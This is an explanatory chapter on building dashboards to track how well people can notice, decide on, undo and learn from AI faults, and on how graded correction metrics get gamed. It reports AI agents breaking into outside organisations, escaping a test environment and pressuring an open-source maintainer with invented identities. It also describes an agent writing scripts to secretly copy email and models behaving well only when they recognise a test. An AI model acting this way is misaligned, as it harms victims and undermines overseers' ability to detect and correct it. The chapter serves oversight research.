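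## Building an indicator dashboard

A dashboard is a short table of indicators that someone updates on a schedule. The list stays the same from one update to the next, and the designers decide in advance what they will do when a number gets worse.

### Starting with the claim

Designers first write down the claim that the dashboard should inform. A claim about correctability could be "When an AI system from a leading developer causes serious trouble in 2027, people will notice within 30 days, decide what to do within a week, fix the fault in every affected product, and not see it return within 90 days." Each part covers one of the four links of correction, so every indicator can test something definite.

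The claim also needs forecasts attached to it, or a bad reading will change nobody's mind. We can use two from earlier examples. The first is the chance that the developer fixes the first major fault of 2027 within 14 days, which started at about 60%. The second is Maya's 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, a developer will try to shut down one of its own agents and fail for at least 30 days.

For each link, the designers then pick one or two indicators that pass the earlier tests of tracking the target, moving early enough and raising few false alarms. They specify a source, an update interval, a starting value, a threshold and a response for each indicator. It is best to look for the source first, because many attractive indicators turn out to have none.

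### Finding the starting values

**Time to notice.** According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that in late July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. The breach of Medicare files went unnoticed from June to August. The median delay across these three cases is about two months.

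The count depends on its starting point. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had begun planning the Hugging Face attack together in early May, and counting from then would give more than ten weeks instead of eight days. Counting from the first unauthorised access is easier because the victim's logs can confirm the date.

**Decide.** OpenAI decided to roll back GPT-4o a day after identifying its flattery, and the US government ordered Claude Fable 5 offline within days of its release. Both faults were already public, so the cases are little help in judging how companies respond to internal warnings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides a rough substitute. It graded 12 developers' published safety plans, and seven scored 0% on involving internal auditors, who could check decisions independently of the people who want to launch. The Future of Life Institute's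 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of developers' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. A yes-or-no indicator of whether a company's leaders have that power may be more informative than the number of auditors, which does not show who can overrule whom.

**Undo.** Of the three test cases for the model question, GPT-4o and Fable 5 count as repaired and Grok does not. How long a capability can still be recalled also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

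The weakness that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment was not new. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Following up on those attempts might have led to a fix before a stronger model arrived.

Another series covers the overall number of problems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) puts the Observatory's July count at more than 300, almost double the June figure.

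| Link | Indicator | Source and interval | Starting value | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Median time from an agent's first break-in to its developer noticing | Incident accounts; after each case | About 2 months | Over 30 days | Press developers to monitor agent tests in real time; raise the shutdown forecast |
| Notice | Share of planted faults that monitoring catches | Developer or auditor; quarterly | Not published | Under 80% | Repair monitoring before the next release |
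| Decide | Days from detection to decision | Record of correction events; after each case | 1 for GPT-4o; 0 for Fable 5 | Over 7 | Ask the developer who could have decided sooner |
| Decide | Developers whose safety plan involves internal auditors | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*; yearly | 5 of 12 | Under 5 | Ask the companies that dropped auditors what replaced them |
| Undo | Time to restore the previous version in a drill | Developer; quarterly | Not published | Over 24 hours, or double the last drill | Repeat the drill before the next release |
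| Undo | Corrections that hold in every affected product on day 14 | Record of correction events; after each case | 2 of 3 | Under half of the latest six | Cut the 14-day forecast to the observed share |
| Undo | Gap between open-weight and closed models | Casper and Mindermann; yearly | 3 to 12 months | Under 3 months for a dangerous capability | Plan defences that do not rely on a recall |
| Learn | Share of corrected faults that return within 90 days | Record of correction events; quarterly | Not published | Over 25% | Retest that developer's earlier repairs |
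| Learn | Break-ins through a weakness that earlier models had met | Incident accounts; after each case | At least 1 in 2026 | 2 at one developer in 12 months | Ask for an outside review of its failed tests |
| All | Monthly loss-of-control reports | Loss of Control Observatory; monthly | Over 300 in July 2026 | Doubles in a month | Read a sample of cases before changing any forecast |

Developers hold the data for the first two unpublished rows but do not release it as a regular series. The third row will stay empty until somebody keeps a record of corrections.

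Even a full table would miss some failures to learn. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection. If so, fixing one fault helped cause another, and a row that tracks only whether old faults return would miss it.

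### Thresholds and triggers

The thresholds above are judgment calls, and the indicator in the first row starts beyond its threshold. It matters most that the designers decide how to respond before an indicator crosses its threshold, when nobody yet has a reason to explain the crossing away. When the indicator is a forecast, they can calculate the response.

Suppose Maya forecasts a 20% chance that some developer will lose the ability to shut down an agent. She thinks the median delay in noticing break-ins has a 60% chance of still being above 30 days at the end of 2027 if such a loss is going to happen, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A delay above 30 days would therefore double her odds from 0.25 to 0.5, raising her forecast to 33%. A delay below 30 days would multiply her odds by 0.40/0.70, lowering her forecast to 12.5%. She can write both updated forecasts into the dashboard a year in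 advance.

She should do this only once for rows that respond to the same event. For example, a single break-in could push two rows over their thresholds if it took months to notice and used a weakness that earlier models had encountered. If she doubled her odds for each row, her forecast would jump to 50% because of one incident.

A threshold also has to be clear enough that two people would agree it had been crossed. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology applied its own six-level warning scale to the summer's incidents and chose Level 2. In one incident, during a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The analysis links this case to the indicators for unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation.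 Under the criteria that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published in February, it could also be Level 3 or 4, like the deleted database. Level 2 is still defensible, because the UK institute found no evidence of harm. But a government that had promised to act at Level 3 would not know whether it had to act.

Each alarm also needs a rule for when it ends. If the first row's alarm ended as soon as the median fell to 29 days, it could switch on and off with every new case. Requiring the median to fall below 20 days first would prevent this.

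### Combining the four links

Readers often want one number. Suppose the designers score each link from 0 to 1, and three links get 0.9 while the fourth gets 0.1. Noticing could be the weak link. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their agents after the summer, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities.

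| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) | 0.52 |
| Minimum | Lowest of the four | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.07 |

The mean is the wrong choice because a good repair process cannot make up for a fault that nobody notices. It also gives the same credit for improving a strong link as for improving the weak one. Raising either by 0.1 adds 0.025 to the mean, but the product rises only from 0.073 to 0.081 if a strong link improves, and doubles to 0.146 if the weak one does.

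If each score is the probability that a link works once the earlier ones have worked, the product is the probability that the whole correction succeeds, about 7%. The geometric mean ranks developers in the same order, but 0.52 could be misread as an even chance of success. If the scores are only grades, there is no reason to multiply them, and the minimum is the best simple summary. But the minimum ignores every link except the weakest, so a developer with 0.1 on all four would get the same result as this one.

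In many cases the designers should publish the four values side by side instead of a single number, which takes up little more room. Turning "two months" and "5 of 12" into scores between 0 and 1 requires arbitrary choices, and those choices can decide the result. A single number also doesn't show who needs to act, since an engineer may be able to speed up a rollback but cannot give an auditor more power.

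### Missing data and changed definitions

When a link has no data, the dashboard should show the range of possible overall scores. If three links score 0.9 and the fourth has no data, the product of all four could be anywhere from 0 to 0.73. Averaging the available scores would give 0.9, which treats the missing link as equal to the others.

Data are also rarely missing at random, because companies have more reason to publish good figures than bad ones. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Disclosure about the effects of models after release was among the weakest. If a figure that a developer used to publish is missing for two updates in a row, the dashboard should treat this as a threshold crossing.

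Changing an indicator's definition causes a subtler problem, because old and new values may no longer be comparable. METR's time horizons for a 50% success rate would be a natural row to add, but the estimates rose unevenly when METR switched to new tasks. GPT-5's rose 56%, from about 137 minutes in August 2025 to 214 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose only 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. No single conversion factor would therefore join the old series to the new one.

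The safest approach is to start a new line on the chart whenever the method changes, test several older models with both methods, and calculate trends only within one version of the method. Alarm thresholds also need converting. Otherwise, GPT-5 would have crossed a threshold set at 180 minutes without any change in the model.

### When a measure reaches the top of its scale

In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A dashboard should record that result as "at least 16 hours". If it recorded "16 hours" for this model and every stronger one, the chart would show a flat line, and readers could easily conclude that progress had stopped.

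Designers can estimate when a test will run out:

time left = doubling time × log₂(ceiling / current value)

GPT-5's 214 minutes was about 2.2 doublings short of the 16-hour ceiling. At the seven-month doubling time in the International AI Safety Report, the tasks should have lasted about 15 months, until November 2026, but they lasted only seven. A replacement test takes time to build and has to overlap with the old one, so designers should start on it while the series is still two or three doublings from its ceiling, and assume recent growth will continue or speed up.

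Once a test can no longer measure higher values, the designers should remove the row's trigger until a replacement test is ready, and say so on the dashboard. They can still use the last reliable value as a lower bound. For example, a reading of at least 16 hours is enough to show that the trigger "the horizon exceeds eight hours" has been met.

### What live dashboards show

The AI Dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, ranks leading models on capabilities and risks. Its Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

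- help with hazardous virology questions;
- resistance to attempts to bypass an agent's safeguards;
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions;
- giving false answers under pressure;
- strategic deception in text-based scenarios;
- harmful actions in text adventure games.

When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The Center runs the tests itself, so the models face the same conditions. But the index is a mean, so a model could become 12 points more willing to help with virology and 12 points less overconfident about exam questions without changing its score. The virology result alone would be more useful to someone worried about biological weapons.

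The same dashboard also includes a measure much closer to correction, a volunteer project's record of disengagements in Tesla's Full Self-Driving cars. A disengagement is when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. A similar measure for AI agents would be how many times per 100 tasks a user stops the agent or reverses what it did. This number would be hard to interpret on its own, because a fall could mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that users have stopped checking.

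*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes how Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, tests models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In MIT's tracker, which sorts incidents by cause, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. An alarm based on total incidents would therefore respond largely to fakes and scams, many of which a rollback would not fix.

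The Loss of Control Observatory is closer to the subject, and Eastern Eye (2026) reports its 2026 total as more than 1,600 incidents. The observatory's operators think this is an undercount, because they rely on people posting on X, and most of this year's posts came from software developers using AI at work. The July jump also coincided with the Hugging Face disclosures, which may have made people quicker to recognise and report similar behaviour. So the response in the last row of the table is to read cases rather than change a forecast.

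These dashboards measure AI systems and the harm they do, but a correctability dashboard must also measure the people and institutions responsible for fixing those systems. Casper and Mindermann describe several ways to collect some of the missing data. Tools for tracing a model's origin, such as watermarks in its weights, could help estimate how many people still run a faulty open-weight version, although determined users can evade them. Identity credentials for AI agents would help investigators find out whose agent was behind a break-in. This is the most developed part of the work, but some popular agents ignore the files that websites use to keep automated visitors out. Tools for detecting and repairing harmful behaviour are less mature and mostly work inside one company's system.

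The largest gap is internal use, where companies run their strongest models first, without outside oversight, and increasingly let AI do the overseeing. Casper and Mindermann write that even basic measures of this automation are missing, including counts of AI subversion incidents. They suggest secure systems that would let outside authorities see the internal uses that regulation covers. Until such systems exist, a public dashboard will usually detect new kinds of failure late. That is a serious weakness if people can learn only from early failures, and the consensus acknowledges that building resilience "benefits from iteration while also offering few opportunities for it".

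### Turning a row into a question

A well-specified row already contains most of a forecasting question. The first row, on how long break-ins go unnoticed, could become the following.

> **Will the developer take more than 30 days to notice the first AI agent break-in disclosed in 2027?** A break-in is access to an outside party's computer system without that party's permission. The question covers only agents that the developer was itself running or testing, where the developer is OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI or a company that takes one of them over. It concerns the first break-in that the developer, the victim or a government body publicly discloses between January 1 and November 30, 2027 (UTC). If several are disclosed on the same day, the one that began earliest counts. The question resolves Yes if more than 30 days passed between the first unauthorised access and the day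 the developer identified it, and No otherwise. Dates come from the developer or, if it gives none, from the victim, then from Reuters or the Associated Press. If a source gives only a month, the access is dated to the last day of that month and the detection to the first. If no date is available by January 31, 2028, or no break-in qualifies, the platform annuls the question.

Two of these rules come from past cases. The question has to specify which break-in counts because Anthropic disclosed three at once. It also needs a rule for dates given only as months, because press accounts date the Medicare breach to June and its discovery to August. That rule uses the shortest possible delay, 32 days, so the case still resolves Yes. The Anthropic case would also resolve Yes, and the Hugging Face case would resolve No. Adding one imaginary Yes and one imaginary No, as before, gives a starting forecast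 of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%.

A forecaster could adjust this in either direction. Tighter monitoring since the summer should shorten delays, but some break-ins disclosed in early 2027 will have begun in 2026, and those took the longest to find. Like any average of detection times, the question leaves out break-ins that nobody notices, so a No would be only weak evidence of good monitoring.

The designers could print the current forecast beside the row's last value. The row changes only when somebody discloses a break-in, but the forecast can move every day. A fall from 60% to 30% by June would be an early sign that informed people expected faster detection. When the question resolves, the new delay goes into the median.

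Forecasters can also help decide which rows to keep by estimating each row's value of information for the shutdown forecast. If most of them expected to learn almost nothing from a slow drill, the designers could drop that row or find a better indicator for the same link.

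## What happens to a correction metric once companies are graded on it

A dashboard works as long as its numbers change only when people's ability to correct AI changes. That becomes doubtful once a regulator, an insurer or a safety index grades companies on those numbers, because a company can then gain by improving its numbers without making its AI easier to correct.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

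In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*. The same essay notes that Goodhart could hardly have opposed all targets, since he advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which began modern inflation targeting. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the regularities Goodhart had in mind are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The times and counts in a record of AI corrections likewise come from a period when hardly anybody rewarded or punished companies for them.

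The social scientist Donald Campbell went further in what is now called Campbell's law. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more it tends "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, some US police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes recorded complaints only after solving them. This made the statistic useless and left victims worse off.

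### Four ways a correction metric can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways pressure on a measure can break its link to the goal it stands in for.

The **regressional** kind comes from noise. Suppose a regulator ranks developers by how quickly they correct faults, and half of the variation in measured speed is real while the other half is luck. A developer measured as 10 days faster than average is then, on average, really only 5 days faster, because high scores partly reflect good luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, since the regulator can discount extreme scores, here by treating a 10-day lead as 5 days.

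Discounting works less well if a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that normally distributed errors do little harm, but that when extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the top scores can be negatively correlated with the goal. Correction times could easily have errors like this. True correction times can't go below zero, which limits how much a developer can gain by being faster. But a developer that starts the clock only when its repair is ready can hide months of delay, so the fastest reported times might belong to the worst developers.

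In the **extremal** kind, pressure to improve the measure pushes it into a range where its old relationship to correctability no longer holds. Cutting rollback time from two days to two hours probably requires better tools and clearer authority. But cutting it to two minutes might require software that reverts a model after any burst of complaints, which would let a coordinated group of users undo a safety update. Rising capability could also break the relationship, even if no one tries to improve the measure. Rollback speed may be a good measure of the ability to correct chatbots but irrelevant to correcting an agent that has copied itself elsewhere.

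**Causal** failures come from the regulator's own action. Suppose developers with good engineers tend to roll back models quickly and notice faults early. A regulator sees the pattern and orders every developer to keep the previous version of its model running on standby servers. Rollbacks become fast everywhere, which is useful, but regulators can no longer use rollback speed to tell which developers notice faults early.

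The **adversarial** kind involves somebody whose goals differ from the regulator's. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, an AI developer that earned credit for each rollback could release trivial faults so that it could roll them back.

### Counting rollbacks as failures or as competence

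A rollback count is unusually easy to game because nobody has settled whether a high number is good. Suppose a developer has ten faults in a year, fixes six of them with rollbacks and announces three of the rollbacks. If a grader treats each announced rollback as a failure, the developer gets its best grade by announcing none. It can still fix all six faults, but outsiders no longer learn when the rollbacks happened, and rival developers lose the chance to test for the same faults. This weakens learning, the fourth link of correction.

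If the grader instead treats each rollback as a sign of competence, the developer can announce all six and then add cosmetic ones. It could ship small updates that it expects to withdraw, or describe an ordinary change of tone as a repair. The count might reach 12 while four serious faults remain unfixed.

The definition of a correction event blocks some of these tricks because it counts each fault only once and requires a published test for a restriction. However, a completed rollback counts without further proof, which is reasonable for a historical record but too lenient for grading companies.

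Grading the share of faults that a developer corrects would be better, but it gives the developer a reason to shorten the list of faults, as the police departments did with complaints. The list therefore has to come from users, journalists and outside testers. A developer could still discourage testers, for example by closing their accounts, and a grader should record that too.

### A model of real and visible effort

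Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding one task can damage another. For example, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores can draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and teaching good writing. In their basic model, a worker does some work without any bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between tasks. If one task is essential but impossible to measure, any bonus for the measurable task moves all effort to it, so the best contract pays a fixed wage.

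That result is too extreme for AI companies, which have their own reasons to be able to fix their products. A modified version gives a company 10 units of effort to split between real correction ability, *r*, and visible signs of it, *v*, such as published drill times and incident reports. The company gains 12√*r* from real ability, because faults lose it customers, and *w* points for each unit of visible signs, where *w* is the weight of the grade. It therefore chooses *r* to maximise

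12√*r* + *w*(10 − *r*)

The maximum is where an extra unit of either kind of effort adds the same value, so 6/√*r* = *w* and *r* = 36/*w*², up to the limit of 10. Suppose the public's benefit is *r*(2 + *v*). Visible signs help the public because users and regulators can act on them, but they have no value without ability behind them.

| Weight of the grade | Real ability | Visible signs | Public benefit |
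|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 27 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 22 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 11 |

A light grade makes the public better off than no grade, because it gives the company a reason to publish information it would otherwise keep to itself. The best weight is about 2.4, with a benefit of 36. Above about 4.2, the public would be better off without the grade. The visible signs improve all the way down the table, so someone who saw only that column would conclude that heavier grading always works. The numbers are invented, and the exact turning point depends on them.

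The model also assumes that effort on one task takes effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if two tasks make each other easier, rewarding the measurable one becomes more attractive. A realistic rollback drill produces a published time and trains the staff who would handle a real fault, so rewarding it is safer than rewarding a well-written incident report.

### How graded measures have drifted

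Some of the best evidence comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). In the early 2000s, the government gave each NHS organisation a yearly star rating that depended heavily on waiting times, and managers could lose their jobs over poor ratings. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the official figures with audits, patient surveys and the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings.

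Reported performance improved. In March 2003, almost nobody on waiting lists for planned hospital admission in England had waited over 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The share of emergency patients who spent over four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

Some of the improvement was false. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said the same. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to meet the eight-minute target, which left a suspicious spike at eight minutes in the records. Because the four-hour clock started when patients entered the hospital, some hospitals kept them waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Several ways of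 gaming a 14-day limit for fixing AI faults would also depend on when the clock starts.

The surveys also suggest that the targets helped shorten waits. The share of patients reporting a wait under four hours rose from 69% to 77% in two years, although patients may misremember times. Officials couldn't easily separate the real gains from the false ones, because nobody systematically audited the data. Bevan and Hood point out that an organisation that appears to have met a target may be providing good care all round, neglecting whatever nobody measures, obeying the target's wording but missing its purpose, or manipulating its figures.

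*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of AI models' results on tests of general ability into a single score, then compared it with the models' results on safety tests. Many safety results rose closely with general ability, so a company could present a smarter model as a safer one without doing any safety work. A correction metric could mislead in a similar way, because a company that gains millions of users will hear about obvious faults sooner even if its own monitoring never improves.

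Some of the same researchers followed up in 2025 with MASK, a test that pressures a model to say something it does not believe. Leading models that did well on tests of truthfulness still often lied, which suggests the two kinds of test measure different things. In 2026, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's safety index said that passing the usual safety benchmarks amounted to clearing "basic functionality".

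A measure can also become unreliable without any cheating. For years, developers competed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded in a published audit that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raised scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. OpenAI had a stake in the result because its own models were being graded, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

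### When the model recognises the test

A company that trains its model on the questions of a known safety test is gaming the measure. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, in which case even an honest developer can publish a misleading result. The International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes such results more likely.

To tell the two apart, testers can measure the same fault on the published test, on a new test of the same kind, and in a sample of ordinary use with similar requests.

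| Fault rate in the published test | In a new test | In ordinary use | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | The developer trained on the published test |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | The published test is still accurate |

New questions prevent a model from relying on questions it has already seen, but it may still recognise that it is being tested. Samples of ordinary use help with both, but they raise privacy problems and reveal little about rare faults. Test recognition matters for correction because developers usually retest a model to show that a repair worked. If the model has learned to recognise the retest and behaves well only there, the developer will record a correction that never happened.

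### Did grading weaken the pause pledges?

The Future of Life Institute publishes an index in which outside experts grade AI companies, mainly on public evidence. It wants the index to create reputational pressure that offsets commercial pressure. In July 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Reputational pressure plainly didn't offset commercial pressure in this case, but that does not mean grading caused the companies to retreat from their pledges.

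These companies weakened the text of the pledge, which the reviewers were reading. A company gaming the metric would have kept the pledge on paper to protect its grade and ignored it in practice. The safety frameworks that the same four companies and xAI published do resemble gaming, because they grew longer and more detailed, yet the reviewers found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

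Competition explains more than grading does, because a company worried mainly about its grade would have no reason to mention its rivals. According to the index, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, and Anthropic replaced its promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, which also depends on competitors. The companies' recent calls for a slowdown would likewise apply only if developers in several countries stopped together.

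The law is a third possible cause. California's SB 53 allows fines for developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a vague promise now carries less legal risk than a firm one. This is a kind of Goodhart pressure, though it comes from legal penalties instead of grades.

The retreat also did little to lower companies' grades in the index. Anthropic kept its overall C+ and still had the best grade for its safety framework, Google DeepMind kept its C, and Meta rose from D to D+. Only OpenAI's overall grade fell, from C+ to C. The index has 37 indicators, so a broken promise about one of them has little effect on a company's overall grade.

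The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). He has an obvious interest in saying so. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, many more than for the first edition, but xAI declined for the first time since then. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

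The evidence therefore favours competition as the main cause of the retreat, with grading too weak to prevent it. It is not conclusive, because there is no comparison group of similar companies that nobody graded. The dates of future changes could help distinguish the two explanations. If competition is responsible, companies should weaken their pledges soon after a rival does so or releases a stronger model, whereas grading should produce a cluster of changes shortly before the index stops collecting evidence.

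Even an accurate record of pledges is only a proxy for what companies do. OpenAI had one of the weakened pledges, yet it announced its two-week training pause a month after the index came out.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The dashboard prints forecasts beside its indicators, and companies can react to those too. Suppose a platform publishes a probability *p* that a developer will miss a 14-day deadline for fixing a fault. The developer dislikes bad publicity, so a higher forecast makes it work harder, and the true probability of a missed deadline is 0.70 − 0.50*p*. An accurate forecaster has to find the value at which the forecast matches its own effect:

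*p* = 0.70 − 0.50*p*, so *p* = 0.70 / 1.50 ≈ 47%

Sometimes no such value exists. Suppose a regulator sends in inspectors whenever the forecast is above 50%, and their visit cuts the chance of a missed deadline from 70% to 20%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, and any forecast of 50% or less is too low. A forecaster who publishes 70% and prompts an inspection can expect a Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, even though the warning worked.

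The platform can avoid this by asking for the probability of a missed deadline *if no inspectors visit*, and annulling the question if they do. Forecasters then neither lose nor gain points for a warning that somebody acted on.

Insiders are a more serious problem when money is involved. An employee who knows that a repair is running late can trade on that knowledge, which is unfair to other traders but makes the price more accurate. An employee who controls the repair can also change the outcome. If the market puts a 60% chance on a repair within 14 days, contracts that pay $1 for a late repair cost about 40 cents each. An employee who controls the repair and buys 50,000 of them for $20,000 makes a $30,000 profit by delaying it until day 15.

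A developer could also bet on its own success to make the published forecast look better, which might be cheap in a market with few traders. Platforms should bar a company's staff from betting on questions that name it, limit the size of bets, and prefer play money for questions whose outcome one manager could decide. A dashboard that uses market prices should show how much money has been bet.

### Remedies, their cost and their evidence

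| Remedy | What it makes harder | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drills | Extra preparation for a known test date | Moderate: staff time and some risk of an outage | Indirect, from hospitals |
| Outside audits | False dates and selective reporting | High for full access, low for spot checks | Fairly good, from hospitals |
| Paired measures | Improving one number at the expense of another | Low once both exist | Mixed |
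| Rotating test items | Training on known questions | Moderate and permanent | Good for leaks, weak for models that recognise tests |
| Unpublished measures | Aiming at the measure at all | Low to run, but the public cannot check the grade | Mostly theoretical |

Doctors reported that some hospitals, knowing which weeks the government would measure emergency waits, drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during those weeks. A developer that knew the date of a rollback drill could just as easily put its best engineers on duty, which is the case for unannounced drills. The developer could limit the risk of an outage by running the drill on a small share of its traffic.

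Spot checks probably catch the most misreporting for the effort. In 2002, auditors checked 41 English hospital trusts and found reporting errors in 19, including deliberate misreporting at three. Even a small sample can detect frequent misreporting. If a developer has misreported 20% of its corrections, an auditor who examines 10 at random has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of finding at least one false entry. If it has misreported only 5%, the chance falls to 40%. The auditor needs access to the developer's logs, which most companies have not agreed to give.

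Pairing measures means grading speed together with something that suffers when staff rush, such as the share of faults that return within 90 days. English hospitals show why this is needed. A parliamentary committee found that one had met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A study described by the research organisation OHE found that waiting-time targets came at the expense of other measures, such as readmissions. In a different field, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) found that averaging several scoring models, of the kind that lenders use, reduces the cost of manipulation. But a pair of measures still leaves some work unmeasured, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that effort will shift away from that work.

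Replacing test questions each year helps avoid the problems that SWE-bench Verified had as a fixed public test, but writing new questions is expensive, and scores are comparable only if some old ones stay. Companies can't target a secret measure, but they also can't learn from it or challenge it, and a regulator could use it to reach whatever verdict it wanted. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of measure and its results, but keep the dates and specific cases secret until after the assessment.

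### An imperfect measure may still beat none

England's wait target for emergency departments looks like a bad measure. The government at first required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, and managers who fell short risked losing their jobs. Doctors responded by admitting people they would otherwise have sent home.

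In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye examined whether the target left patients worse off. They used the bunching of recorded times just under four hours to identify affected patients. These patients spent 21 minutes less in the department and received more intensive treatment, and the 2018 working paper reports that their mortality fell by 14%. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the share of affected patients who died within a year of the visit fell from 9% to 8.7%, which would mean around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The researchers think shorter waits were the main reason. The target distorted medical decisions and some hospitals gamed it, but it probably still saved lives at an acceptable cost.

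People who study targets disagree about when this will happen. LSE's *Improving public services*, a summary of Bevan's research, argues that targets with penalties work when the measure captures something important and is hard to manipulate, and gives ambulance response times as an example. Moullin (2018), in *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, uses the same service to illustrate a bad target, and the "corrected" times support him. Both accept that hospital waiting times improved. According to Moullin, the number of people waiting over nine months for admission fell from 175,000 in 1997 to 223 in 2004.

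The case for grading AI companies on correction is therefore fairly strong, especially since the alternative is to rely on whatever they choose to announce. A good first metric is the time from an outsider's first report of a fault to an independent retest, because the developer controls neither date. Graders should give it moderate weight and be ready to replace it.

Because England records deaths, and hospitals cannot easily hide them, Gruber and colleagues could show that the hospital target helped. Outside testers can do a similar check for everyday AI faults by seeing whether the fault is gone. But after a failure that nobody survives, there would be no record like England's, so a grader could not discover that the measure had been misleading.
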